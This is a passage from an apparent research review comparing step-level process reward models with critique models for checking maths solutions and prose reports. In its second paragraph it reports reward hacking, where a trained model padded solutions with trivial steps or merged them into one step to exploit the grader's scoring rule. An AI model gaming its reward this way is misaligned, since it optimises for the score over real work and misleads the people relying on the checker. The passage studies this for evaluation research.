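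Rahman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the richer feedback in rationales, but the smaller model never received the rationales. Apart from a format check, its reward depended only on the grader's final verdict, so writing a rationale can have helped only by changing that verdict. The two results don't conflict, because judging a whole solution is a different task from finding its first wrong step.

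The smaller model also learned to exploit the graders. In one version, 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps that the grader marked correct. The model began splitting simple sums into many steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. Under another rule, the model put its whole solution into a single step. A chatbot trained on a step grader's scores might similarly write reports full of trivial steps, or merge steps that a checker needs to see separately.

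### Labels, computing time and false alarms

A process reward model needs many labelled steps to learn to grade. PRM800K required about 800,000 human labels, and Pisano and Navigli point out that labellers could qualify with 75% agreement with reference labels, so up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Rahman and colleagues used a larger model instead of human labellers. It checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, roughly a million checks in all, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. When the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, they agreed with 89% of the majority verdicts, compared with 76% when the larger model had checked each solution only once.

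Critique has a considerable practical advantage for reports because a general model can write critiques without step labels, which someone would first have to collect. Specialized critics such as CriticGPT, however, need their own training data.

Critics also don't need an answer to be divided into steps. But ProcessBench and DeltaBench both divided the text beforehand, so we don't know how much worse the critics would have done with undivided prose.

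Step grading usually takes less computing than critique once the grader exists. A process reward model that gives scores can read a solution once and produce one number per step, while a critic has to write out its reasoning. QwQ's best results took eight critiques per solution. Examining only the doubtful passages closely can save time. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang and colleagues break a passage into smaller steps only if it seems to follow from the earlier passages but doesn't support the next one.

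Neither method consistently raises fewer false alarms. The effect on an editor's workload also depends on how many answers are sound, which the ProcessBench score doesn't take into account. Suppose an editor has 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. With the Omni-MATH rates, three of the checkers would produce these results:

| Checker | Errors located | False alarms on sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 6 | 11 |
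| GPT-4o | 9 | 28 |
| o1-mini | 15 | 7 |

Of the first two checkers, GPT-4o scores higher on this set (53.5 against 44.3), but it would find only three more errors and raise 17 more false alarms. An editor with little time might reasonably prefer the step grader. Each checker would also name the wrong step in some of the flawed answers, which the table doesn't show.

Editors can do more with a correct critique than with a bare score or verdict. But a wrong explanation can do more harm than a wrong score because people may believe it, as they often did with ChatGPT's explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

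ProcessBench and DeltaBench don't measure this benefit or this risk. A critic gets full credit for naming the right step even if its explanation is nonsense.

### What the mathematical results suggest about prose

None of these three comparisons uses long prose answers in which every fact is true but some conclusions don't follow. They do suggest that a strong general model may be a better checker than a small specialized grader, though a weak general model probably won't be. They also suggest that a critic may miss more in a long report than in a short one, so it could help to give it one conclusion at a time, along with the premises.

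General models may have a larger advantage outside mathematics. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the gap was 5 points in mathematics and 26 points in science and logic. Pisano and Navigli also cite a 2026 study by Molfese and colleagues in which leading process reward models did poorly on commonsense reasoning. A checker needs common sense to see, for instance, that night buses can't prevent many daytime injuries.

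Most of these graders were trained only on mathematics, so the results don't show that step grading is a bad method for prose. DeltaBench's results are less discouraging, because both of its Qwen graders did better on general reasoning than on mathematics. But most of the critics did too, so the general questions may have been easier to check.

The mathematical scores don't measure what share of bad conclusions either method would catch in a report. A mathematics solution usually contains what a checker needs to judge it. The answer also contains what a checker needs to judge the ridership figure, since it gives both populations. But a checker judging the claim about road injuries has to think of causes the answer doesn't mention and decide how much evidence is enough. Experts in mathematics failed to agree on nearly a third of the ProcessBench solutions, and people would probably disagree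 about causal claims at least as often.

A direct test could use pairs of prose answers that contain the same true facts, with one answer drawing a sound conclusion, such as 14% ridership, and the other an unsound one, such as 20%. Researchers could train copies of one model to give verdicts alone, to give a rationale before each verdict, or to criticize the whole answer at once. They would count the errors each copy located and the false alarms it raised. They would then give each kind of output to editors and count how many bad conclusions the editors corrected and how many good ones they spoiled.
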